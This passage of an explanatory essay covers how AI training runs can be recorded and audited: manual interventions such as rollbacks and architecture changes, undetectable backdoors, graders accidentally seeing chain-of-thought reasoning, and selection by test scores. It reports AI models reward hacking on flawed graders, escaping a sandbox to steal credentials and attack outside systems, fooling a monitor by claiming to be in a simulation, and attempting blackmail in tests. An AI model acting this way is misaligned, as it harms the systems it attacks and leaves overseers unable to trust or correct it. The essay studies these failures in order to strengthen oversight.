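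The other method is hard to detect even by inspecting the weights. It applies to a type of learning called random Fourier features. The program draws a large set of random numbers, which determine the features of the input that the classifier will use, and then fits the classifier to the data using those features. The company follows this procedure on the bank's data, except that it replaces the random numbers with ones that have a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the classifier's answer by changing an input slightly.

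Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one, even when the program has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard to solve, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The researchers also give a similar construction for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers rely on similar ones.

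The result shows what is possible in principle for classifiers built on random features. The proof doesn't apply to large language models trained in the usual way, and the result isn't evidence that any company has done this.

Tests and inspection can't detect this kind of backdoor, which is a reason to keep a training record, but an ordinary record wouldn't reveal it either. The auditor could have the data, the code and every random number, and still find nothing wrong. Knowing where the random numbers came from would help. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, that the trainer could prove it had sampled them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. A training record that lists the seeds therefore needs to show that the developer couldn't choose them freely. There is also a risk that a company willing to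 plant a backdoor might falsify the record.

### Faults that developers found in their own records

Most departures from a training plan are accidents, and records are much better at exposing those. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to use software tools, reports that the reward on one group of tasks repeatedly collapsed during reinforcement learning. It traces the collapses to a grader that was too lenient about invalid commands. At step 93, one attempt received the full reward of 1.0, even though the software had rejected its commands 90 times in 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 attempts in that group contained rejected commands.

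The team went back to the checkpoint from step 70 and added a penalty for badly formed commands. When the model deteriorated again at step 146, they went back to step 130 and allowed shorter attempts. Training then stayed stable through step 270. A tester given only a model from the repaired run could not tell that the grader had once rewarded useless behaviour, or know which tasks to check for traces of it.

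In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported a subtler fault, involving the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. People can monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to cheat. Monitoring works best if the reasoning doesn't affect the reward. If the grader can see the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that the grader scores highly, without changing how the model behaves.

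The AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes Anthropic's case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of the training episodes (attempts at a task) of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood gives no dates but writes that the error "went unnoticed for a long time". Anthropic had already found another error of the same kind in Opus 4.6's training that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end.

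Testing the finished model would have been a poor way to find this fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the model as the best-aligned the company had trained, by essentially all available measures. A model that has learned to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning would look better to anyone monitoring that reasoning. The fault may well have done little harm, but whether the grader received the reasoning is a fact about the training process, and it can be checked directly in the stored inputs to the grader.

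OpenAI's case shows more clearly why stored records are useful, because the company needed them to check old training runs for this kind of error. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built an automatic detector, ran it over earlier runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. It reported this in May 2026. For one of those models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

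OpenAI then tried to find out whether the error had mattered. It compared graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no clear difference in the rewards they gave. It also measured how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and the score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

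The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the effects were probably small. The evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the error had raised about the risk of deploying the models. The remaining doubt was about rare effects. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without necessarily changing either of OpenAI's measurements. The reviewer put the chance that the training had made the models suppress such statements at roughly 3%. Rerunning the training of one model provided evidence against a large effect, but it couldn't rule out a narrow one, and it didn't directly test the other model.

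### Secrecy and the size of the record

To judge how serious a weak influence on the reward would be, the reviewer needed to know how much reinforcement learning the models had gone through. OpenAI's staff knew the figure but left it out because it is commercially sensitive, so the reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If that guess is right and the reasoning influenced the grader in 1% of the affected cases, training would still have included up to 1.5 billion tokens with distorted rewards.

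Developers can keep such figures from competitors and still show them to an evaluator in confidence. The public version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), in which the company reported its own error, leaves out some text to protect commercial information or prevent misuse. Anthropic's technical staff can read the full text, and the company says it will show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the omissions are appropriate. For the cybersecurity incidents, it has agreed to give METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information, under an initial eight-week agreement. Other readers still have to rely on what the reviewers tell them.

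Although nobody can read millions of training transcripts, a small random sample can reveal a common fault. Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have exposed Anthropic's larger error, if the reviewer knew what to look for. If 8% of episodes are affected, the probability that 100 random ones are all unaffected is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. Redwood therefore also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in stored episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

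Computers can search a large number of transcripts, though not always reliably. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it overlooked a batch, which staff came across while putting together files for METR.

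An AI used to search a training record can also be misled by the text in it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. An auditor who uses AI to search a training record should therefore check how well the AI finds known faults.

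### Tracing behaviour back to the reward

Finding a fault in training is only useful for judging the model if it helps predict what the model will do. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by introducing faults on purpose. They took a checkpoint of a large Claude model and gave it further reinforcement learning on 80 flawed environments from the company's real training. An environment is a set of tasks together with the software and the grader for them, and the flaws in these environments let a model get a high reward by cheating.

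The original checkpoint never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in the researchers' tests. After the training, the model broke out of its restricted environment in simulated cybersecurity tests, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader.

The model appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. One takeaway from the project was that misalignment in such a model is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic could make the model misbehave on other requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.

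There is no agreed explanation for why this behavior was confined to graded tasks. In 2025, other researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The effect disappeared when the user gave an innocent reason for wanting the code. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the Claude model might similarly treat gaming a grader as an acceptable part of its work, and so had no reason to behave badly elsewhere. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist proposes instead that quick habits, such as a style of writing, spread from graded tasks to ordinary use, but elaborate plans to reach a goal do not.

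An evaluator could have discovered the misbehaviour without a record of the training. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the company Hugging Face, the specially trained model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and eight ordinary Claude models never did. But evaluators can't run every possible test, and a list of the flawed training environments would have given them a strong reason to choose tests with a visible grader and an opportunity to cheat. Qi and colleagues deliberately concentrated the flaws, so training with fewer flawed tasks might have led to a much milder result.

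Faulty graders can also encourage traits that they don't reward directly. Redwood Research has proposed a general account of this, in which training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes its own selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes a related idea measurable with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In a simplified form, it is

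$$\Delta T = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, r)}{\bar r}$$

Here s is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and T is the share of answers that have it. The reward is r, and its average is r̄. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to get higher rewards. This version assumes that each update makes an answer more or less common in proportion to its reward.

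Suppose a model gives 100 answers and flatters the user in 20 of them. The grader checks only whether the answers are correct, and gives a reward of 1 to 15 of the flattering answers and 40 of the other 80. The average reward is 0.55, and the covariance between flattery and reward is 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.04. The equation therefore predicts that the share of flattering answers will rise by 0.04/0.55, or about 7 percentage points, even though the grader doesn't reward flattery itself. Counting gives the same result, because 15 of the 55 rewarded answers, or 27%, are flattering.

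In a controlled experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with answer quality, which determined the reward. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, traits that correlated negatively became rarer, and the equation closely matched these changes. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not change.

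An auditor needs the stored answers and rewards to do such a calculation, because they can't be recovered from the final weights. Somebody also has to name the trait and recognise it in the answers. The calculation can't separate two motives that produce the same answers, such as wanting to help and wanting a high score. Redwood's account allows for this by treating some patterns as more likely than others before any reward is given.

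### What the record adds, and what it leaves out

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault, and that tests pass 45 of these and 940 of the 950 sound models. A model that passes still has a 4.6% chance of being faulty, only slightly lower than the 5% chance before testing.

Now suppose that, among the models that passed, the training records contain a particular warning sign for 27 of the faulty ones and 47 of the sound ones. A model with the sign has a 36% chance of being faulty, compared with 2% for a model without it. An evaluator who has the records can therefore tell which models need a closer look, even though most models with the sign are sound.

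How much records help in practice depends on how often faults leave such signs. Anthropic groups possible sources of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) by whether data from post-training, the stages after pretraining, could reveal them. The data could reveal a task that rewards a specific bad behaviour, such as a poisoned example or a grader that accepts cheating. They could also reveal mildly bad behaviour that the reward encourages and that later develops into something worse.

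Other sources would be much harder to see. A model might pick up a bad habit in pretraining that later training fails to remove, which Anthropic believes is how some Claude models came to attempt blackmail in tests. The data might be badly balanced even though each example looks harmless on its own. Or the model might deliberately produce harmless-looking answers during training. An auditor who found nothing suspicious in the post-training data would still have to consider all these possibilities.

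Even a developer with complete access can fail to find a cause. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the model's tendency to explain away evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. It found milder forms of this biased reasoning in a few percent of training episodes, but they didn't become more common during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless or dishonest actions as acceptable. These cases clustered in tasks where flaws had made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic suspects that cheating on flawed tasks contributed to some of the misbehaviour. It used the record to narrow down the possibilities and identify environments to repair, but found no definitive root cause.

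Testing alone is often good enough when a failure would do little harm and be easy to reverse. If a model sorts holiday photographs, its owner can correct the mistakes, and a full training record would take more work than it saved. Anthropic has made a version of this claim for more capable models, though its assessment also used a review of the training environments and monitoring of the training data. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk, and that its assessment would probably have detected a model that was consistently pursuing bad goals. Redwood grants that errors in the current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

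People often decide what to use a model for after its developers have trained it. The same language model might first draft emails and later manage a company's servers. Testers can write new tests when the stakes rise, but developers can't go back and record reasons or save checkpoints they didn't think they would need.

### Procedural regularity

Records can also matter when a model has no hidden faults. A winning lottery number looks the same whether or not somebody rigged the draw, so the only way to find out if the draw was fair is to examine how the organisers ran it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues apply this idea to decisions made by computers and call it procedural regularity. It requires the same rule in every case, and a reliable record that the organisation fixed the rule before it knew whom the decisions would affect. Anyone checking should be able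 to reproduce each decision from the rule and its inputs. If the rule uses random numbers, no interested party should be able to control them. The bank in Goldwasser's example would need the same safeguard.

Kroll and colleagues wrote about decisions on individuals, such as the award of visas by lottery, but developers of AI models make comparable promises about training. A developer might promise to leave out the work of writers who have opted out, or to choose the final checkpoint by a test named in advance. A writer who opted out but whose book was used in training has a complaint even if the model never repeats a word of the book and passes every safety test, because the complaint is about how the developer behaved.

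The approach also partly addresses the worry about trade secrets. An organisation can publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rule without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. It can later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a decision followed the rule while still keeping the rule secret. Doing this for training is much more demanding. Goldwasser and colleagues note that proving a computation correct takes considerably more work than doing it.

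Developers also need to have settled on a rule beforehand. In an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, the reasoning was also visible to the training oversight, which Redwood Research attributes to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid this. An auditor of that run could establish what the grader was shown, but would have no written rule to compare it with.

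## Adjusting a training run by hand

A manual intervention is a change to a training run, its data, its reward or its weights that someone decides to make after seeing results, rather than one prescribed by a procedure fixed in advance.

A change planned before training, such as lowering the learning rate at update 100,000, isn't a manual intervention, however much it affects the model. The Olmo 3 team did intervene when it stretched its learning-rate curve partway through a run. Hugging Face uses "intervention" for both kinds of change. It planned from the start to give its 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3 better mathematics and code data in the second stage. With the earlier SmolLM2, it built new datasets and added them mid-run because the model was behind in those subjects. Only the SmolLM2 change meets the definition used here.

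An automatic rule can respond to results without anyone intervening. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the 300-billion-weight model Ling, describes a training program that skips an update when the loss suddenly rises and returns the data to later batches at random. If the loss stays high, the program lowers the learning rate. These responses are part of the procedure if the rule was written before the run. Switching on such a rule mid-run because the loss looks bad is an intervention, though the skips that follow are not.

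An engineer who watches the loss and decides which batches to skip has intervened by hand, even if a written rule would have skipped the same batches and produced identical final weights. Another team could apply the rule to its own run, but not the engineer's judgement.

The same test applies to an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by itself. An agent that only executes the written rule is not intervening manually. If it studies the loss curve and decides which batches to skip, that is a manual intervention, even though no person touched the run. This is true even if the plan puts the agent in charge of loss spikes, because such a plan specifies who decides but not what to do.

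The date of a rule also matters, because an undated rule written after seeing the results looks like one chosen in advance. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), one run's validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, jumped from 1.46 to 6.99. After seeing that run's test scores, the team defined a run as diverged if its validation loss rose above 1.5 times its best earlier value, and excluded the run. The paper calls this rule a post hoc diagnostic. Excluding a run chooses between models rather than changing one, but a rule for skipping batches can also be written after the results are known.

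Restarting after a machine fails is not an intervention if training continues unchanged from the latest checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models describes the training of six open models, treats automatic restarts as routine and uses "interventions" only for deliberate human changes to the configuration, data or code.

A change made for reasons unrelated to the results also falls outside the definition. Marin, an open project that trained a 32-billion-weight model, cut its batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 when it went from four groups of chips to three, because 8,192 isn't divisible by three. It had been using chips that other users could reclaim, and when those became scarce it moved to dedicated ones, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The smaller batch still affected the model, so a training record should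 include the change.

### How a loss spike happens

Loss spikes are a common reason to intervene in pretraining, and they can occur even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model's output is the product of its weights, the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for each weight is then the error times the other weight.

If the weights start at 2.2 and 0.5, the answer is 1.1, an error of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first update changes the weights to 2.175 and 0.39 and the answer to about 0.85. The error is now −0.15, because the step overshot the target and ended further away on the other side. The next errors are 0.22, −0.34 and 0.47. After the seventh update, the error is −0.94 and the loss is 0.44, nearly 90 times its starting value of 0.005.

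Then the model recovers without help. Near the target, the errors grow with each step when the sum of the squared weights is above a threshold of 2 divided by the learning rate, and that threshold is 4 here. The sum starts at 5.09, but the large jumps bring it down to 3.07 by the seventh update, and three updates later the error is only 0.13. The model is a version of the "catapult" model, which *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents as the smallest model with a loss spike. The paper leaves open whether spikes in large runs work the same way.

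At least one other cause is better understood. Adam adjusts the size of its steps using a running average of past squared gradients. *COPUS* (2026) explains that when engineers increase the batch size and the learning rate together, this average takes a few updates to catch up, and the steps are too large until then.

The K2 Team's runs suggest that bad data don't fully explain spikes. Its models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights received the same batches at every update, but the team rolled the smaller one back 43 times and the larger one 13 times. If certain batches caused spikes regardless of the model, these counts should be closer, although they also depend on how the staff chose to respond.

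There is little time to act before a loss spike. *SPAM* (2025) found that jumps in the gradient typically came before jumps in the loss, but often by only an update or two in its very small models. The K2 Team found that the gradient norm of its largest model rose clearly only in the last ten updates before a spike, and it suspects that this rise is already part of the spike.

Many spikes need no response. *Every FLOP Counts* distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few updates and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower a model's benchmark scores almost to chance.

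### Rescuing a run

To rescue a run, a team stops it, loads a checkpoint from before the spike and resumes training from there. If the spike recurs, the team can load an earlier checkpoint, skip some data, lower the learning rate, or change the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) or the architecture.

The training run for the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion weights, saved a checkpoint about every 250 updates. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the recent losses. If ten updates in a row had a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2, the program returned the run to the last checkpoint before the spike. These thresholds suit a loss of about 0.9, so someone has to retune them when the loss shifts. When the team changed the data mix, the average loss rose from 0.88 at the end of the first phase to 1.10 at the start of the second.

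Near update 199,555 of one phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from update 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Of ten attempts, six reached update 199,538, and five of those spiked there. Going back to update 196,000 got the run past this point, but more spikes followed a few hundred updates later. The run restarted more than forty times from update 200,500 before a rollback to update 200,000 got it through. The team had deliberately set no limit on these restarts. Repeated failures alert an engineer, who decides how far to go back.

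Over 450,000 pretraining updates, the team rolled this model back past its latest checkpoint 40 times. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 updates, or about 141 billion tokens of training. The count combines automatic and manual rollbacks, so it doesn't show how many were manual. The team's 3.7-billion-weight model had only one such rollback.

Spikes also continued later into training than in the team's previous model, *K2-V2* (2025). The team suspects the cause was the learning rate, which it held at its peak throughout pretraining. In its smallest new model, whose learning rate fell gradually, 91% of the spikes came in the first 40% of the run.

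According to *COPUS*, Google's developers got PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, past roughly 20 loss spikes in 2022. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 updates earlier and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. In later experiments on small models, reported in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) skipped the batches that triggered spikes and restored the earlier optimizer state, but this only postponed the next spikes. They conclude that the spikes come partly from the weights or the optimizer state.

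Meta's OPT-175B, also from 2022, needed a wider range of changes. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures. Most of these restarts don't count as interventions, but when the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. Early in training they also reduced the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3. Clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds the limit, so with a limit of 1.0, a gradient of norm 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to a fifth of its size. They also tried plain gradient descent in place of Adam, saw progress stall, and switched back.

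Marin made a similar series of repairs in 2025. Its 32-billion-weight model had frequent spikes, and around update 56,400 the team cut the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2. Later it limited the size of the updates themselves and began skipping unusually large ones. At best, these measures softened the spikes. At update 80,000, when the team could no longer avoid the spikes, it rebuilt the optimizer state from the last good checkpoint, which helped for a few thousand updates. Then it tried a different optimizer, but the loss eventually began to climb.

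### Changing the network during training

The Marin team finally changed the architecture. It kept the weights from update 80,000 but added QK-Norm, which rescales the lists of numbers a model uses to compare tokens so that they can't grow without limit. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. The final model was therefore trained with one architecture for its first 2.7 trillion tokens and another for the remaining 3.8 trillion.

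OpenAI had made much more frequent changes to OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) calls such a change "surgery" and reports more than twenty over ten months, along with many failed attempts. A companion paper, *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (2019), lists 18 major surgeries.

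The aim of surgery was to give the network new inputs or larger layers without losing its skill. In the simplest case, the new network must choose its actions exactly as the old one did:

$$\hat\pi_{\hat\theta}(o) = \pi_\theta(o) \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

Here π is the function that turns an observation of the game into probabilities for each action, θ is the old list of weights, and the hats mark the new network. The small model from the first section, which predicted y as 1.4x + 0.3, shows one way to do this. Engineers can add a second input z by writing the formula as 1.4x + 0·z + 0.3, which gives the same predictions as before. Training can then move the new weight away from zero.

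The team performed some surgeries because of what it had learned in experiments. It had to perform others because the game's publisher had changed the rules, so those fall outside the strict definition of manual intervention. The team moved to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the champions, which it couldn't have done if it had needed to retrain from scratch.

Afterwards, the team trained a second network from scratch using only the final settings. It used about 20% as much computing power as the first and beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. So surgery had allowed the project to continue, but the patched network levelled off at a lower skill than the new one reached.

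### Merging and editing weights

People can also change a model's weights without a training step. In merging, they combine the weights of two or more models, often by averaging. In the first section, training the small model on the data in two different orders gave w = 1.56 and b = 0.48 in one run, and w = 1.74 and b = 0.54 in the other. Averaging the two results gives w = 1.65 and b = 0.51, a model that neither run produced.

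Merging models can be a standard step in training or a manual intervention. The K2 Team averaged the last few pretraining checkpoints of most of its models instead of lowering the learning rate. It also trained five specialist versions of its largest model, on areas such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged them in a few minutes. The Olmo 3 team intervened manually when it decided to average two of its models after comparing their results.

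*Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) shows why developers find merging attractive. Training a finished model on a new task, by either of two methods, did not improve its overall performance. With the best settings, merging in weights from an earlier checkpoint improved it on both old and new tasks. For Olmo 3, the best checkpoint to merge came from before the end of pretraining. The researchers couldn't look for such a checkpoint for the Qwen3 models because their developers released only the final pretrained version.

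In editing, someone calculates a change to the weights that should alter a particular behaviour, such as the answer to one factual question. A layer of the model multiplies an input list of numbers, k, by a table of weights, W. To make the output v* instead of Wk, an editor can use

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

The new table gives exactly v* for the input k. Outputs for inputs at right angles to k stay the same, but outputs for inputs that resemble k also change. If k is (1, 0), for example, the output for (0.6, 0.8) changes by 60% as much as the output for k. An edit meant for one fact can therefore alter answers to related questions.

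A log of losses and batches doesn't show merging or editing of weights, so the record has to list each operation separately, with the weights before and after it. This makes the operation easy to check, since recomputing an average takes minutes instead of the weeks needed for retraining.

### Repeating and explaining a repaired run

Someone who follows the original recipe for a heavily repaired model will get a different model. The OPT paper describes the planned learning-rate schedule and also plots the "empirical" one that the run followed after all the changes. Other reports leave repairs out of their charts. In *Memory³* (2024), the developers mention in the text that they restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a smaller learning rate whenever the loss diverged badly, so the published loss curve doesn't show the divergences.

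Publishing every manual change along with the recipe is enough to reconstruct the run's history, but another team may not be able to use the list. In the K2 run, six replays of the same stretch reached update 199,538, and one of them passed it without a spike. A team that copies the rollbacks by update number may find that its own run spikes somewhere else. The team needs the reasons for the changes so that it can respond to its own spikes in the same way.

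Retraining from scratch with the final settings, as OpenAI did, is a stronger response. It shows whether those settings work for a full run, but it produces a new model that needs its own tests.

Interventions can also make it harder to find the cause of a later defect. Isolating a cause requires two runs that differ in one respect, but people usually intervene in a run already in trouble, and often change several things at once. Planned changes can create the same problem. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, notes that the training loss dropped just when the learning rate began to fall, the data mix changed and the texts became longer. The loss curve therefore can't show how much each change contributed.

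Saved checkpoints make it possible to separate such causes afterwards. *Rewriting History* (2025) took early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models, altered particular documents in the data that came next, and trained again to see the effect. The smaller model's existing checkpoints were too far apart, so the researchers first had to retrain 10,000 updates, saving a checkpoint every 500. The method tests one suspected cause at a time and needs the original data in their original order. Repeating it for dozens of interventions in a very large run would take a lot of compute.

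### Knowledge that only a few people have

Rescuing a training run depends on skills that are hard to write down. Zhang and colleagues chose restart points by looking at two internal measurements. They wanted one to be "healthy" at the restart point and the other to fall afterwards. The K2 Team lets the engineer decide how far to roll back. Marin added its rule for skipping large updates after a researcher outside the project suggested it. If the people who make such decisions leave, those who remain may have the settings but not know when to change them.

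Logbooks preserve some of this. Zhang and colleagues released their logbook with the models. A forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes it as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. Marin wrote its account of an earlier 8-billion-weight model only after the run, and warns that it may contain minor inaccuracies.

Decisions to do nothing should go in the log too. According to the public notes on *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, an earlier run by the Allen Institute for AI, the team saw repeated spikes but carried on because the model always recovered. The team later came to believe a bad random draw of the starting weights had caused them. Without the notes, an auditor couldn't tell whether the team had judged the spikes harmless or missed them.

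### Repairs that hide a fault

Going back to a checkpoint removes the spike but may leave its cause in place. The *Memory³* team kept lowering the learning rate to get past divergences until this no longer worked, and training stopped at about 3.1 trillion tokens. The team began the next stage from the latest checkpoint, just before the breakdown. That stage was supposed to last 4 trillion tokens but failed after about 120 billion. The team suggests that the checkpoint was already close to diverging.

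Chen and colleagues traced one such fault in small models to rounding. The last layer of a language model gives every token a score, and the differences between scores determine the probabilities. Adam tends to push all the scores in the same direction. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged. But computers often store these numbers in a 16-bit format with few digits. The format can store scores of 2 and 2.5 exactly. If both rise by 256, they become 258 and 258.5, but the format can store only even numbers in that range, so both are rounded to 258 and the difference disappears.

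A model with this fault can look healthy for most of its training. Chen and colleagues compared two models with 404 million weights that differed in their learning rates. The models' losses were nearly identical for most of the run, but then the one with the higher rate worsened and never recovered, which the researchers call a time-bomb spike. In another experiment, calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers kept the model stable to the end of the run. The researchers raised the learning rates to provoke spikes, and none of their models had more than 1.4 billion weights, so large commercial runs may rarely have this problem. Even so, the experiments show that a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that a repair has worked.

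SmolLM3 had a fault that did not show in its loss curve, but after a trillion tokens the model was scoring below a smaller predecessor at the same stage. Hugging Face had split the model's weights across pairs of GPUs and given both halves the same seed, so their starting weights were correlated when they should have been independent. The team found the fault by training a smaller model with and without the split. It then corrected the seeds and restarted the run, because no later adjustment would have replaced the bad starting weights.

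The best protection is to keep looking for the cause after the loss goes back down. Marin made many fixes to clipping and optimizer state, but the loss spikes ended only when it changed the architecture. A team can also watch measurements other than the loss, such as the size of the scores in the last layer.

### Covert changes by insiders

Anyone allowed to fix a run by hand can also tamper with it. An insider could add poisoned documents to the data after a rollback, change what a grader rewards, or edit the weights between the last checkpoint and the release. The 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in the previous section's experiments would make up just over 1% of one batch in the largest K2-Horizon run. Such a change is easier to hide in a run with many legitimate interventions, because one more restart attracts no attention.

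None of the runs in this section shows signs of sabotage. But Marin's experience shows how long a change can go unnoticed, even in an open project whose staff are watching the run closely. The team accidentally switched off its limit on update size for a few thousand updates between about update 74,000 and update 80,000, just as the model became more unstable.

A developer can require a second person to approve each change, and keep the log where the person making the change can't alter it. It can also store a hash of every checkpoint, a short code calculated from the file, which will almost certainly be different if the file changes. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the developers compared hashes on the updates they repeated after each restart, to confirm that the run had resumed correctly. These controls make it harder to change a run secretly, but they help less against an insider who logs the change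 openly and gives a false reason for it, such as a spike that supposedly required new data.

### The case for intervening

A team that never intervened would have to accept a damaged model or start again after every serious problem. Berner and colleagues estimate that training from scratch after each major surgery would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they admit they would probably have made fewer changes in that case. Marin changed its architecture without restarting, which avoided repeating 2.7 trillion tokens of training, about 42% of the final total. The K2 Team's deepest rollback on its largest model undid less than 1% of that model's pretraining.

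OpenAI's clean rerun used settings that the team had worked out only by repeatedly changing the first network, so it doesn't prove that starting again would have been better. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the environment is ready and well understood from the start, which is more realistic for a second model than for a first.

Interventions can also lead to better procedures. The K2 Team based its automatic monitor on the one it had used for its previous model, so responses that once depended on someone watching the loss became a written rule. An auditor may find a run with forty logged rollbacks easier to assess than one with no recorded interventions, if nobody can show that the second run's record is complete.

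### When an AI agent intervenes

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models lead 26% of its AI research and development. This figure covers all research and development, so it doesn't measure how often a model changes a training run in progress. But agents are well suited to looking after a run, because spikes can happen at any hour and an agent could read the measurements, choose a checkpoint and resume training while the engineers sleep.

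An agent's judgement is in one respect easier to examine than an engineer's, because the agent can be shown the same loss curve again with no memory of what happened next. A developer that keeps the agent's exact version, instructions and inputs can rerun the decision a hundred times. If the agent skips the batch 95 times and lowers the learning rate 5 times, an auditor learns how predictable the intervention was. This check is impossible if the developer has deleted that version of the agent.

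The agent's written explanation is less dependable, because it may be fluent and complete without giving the real reason for the choice. Anthropic's tests after the cybersecurity incidents showed that a model's reasoning can mislead an AI monitor, so an auditor should compare the explanation with the measurements the agent had when it made the choice. An agent may also make hundreds of small changes that no person has time to review. If a developer uses the same agent on every run, it can repeat a mistake in all of them.

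An agent that can change the data, grader or weights is an insider, whatever its intentions, so the controls on staff should apply to it. It shouldn't be able to edit the log of its own actions, and a second copy of the same model is a poor choice of approver for those actions because it may miss the same problems. The log should also record who gave the agent its permissions, because a regulator can question that person about a change but can't hold the agent responsible for it.

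## Choosing and patching models by their test results

Developers also make decisions between runs. They may train several models from the same recipe with different seeds and keep the best, or release the checkpoint with the highest score. They may also train again after a failed evaluation, or change the data or the reward to remove a behaviour found in testing. Retraining on altered data is a manual intervention in the strict sense, but choosing among finished models isn't.

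All of these decisions make the test that prompted them weaker evidence about the model. A score is good evidence if the developer would have released the same model whatever the score was. When the developer uses the score to help choose which model to release, a high score may mean only that the developer kept trying until something scored well.

### The best of twenty seeds

Suppose a team trains one recipe with 20 seeds, and the models' benchmark scores vary around a mean μ with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is

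$$E[\max] = \mu + 1.87 \times 0.5 \approx \mu + 0.93$$

The factor 1.87 is the average value of the largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows slowly with the number of draws. On average, the best of 2 models would score 0.28 points above the mean, the best of 10 would score 0.77 above it, and the best of 100 would score 1.25 above it.

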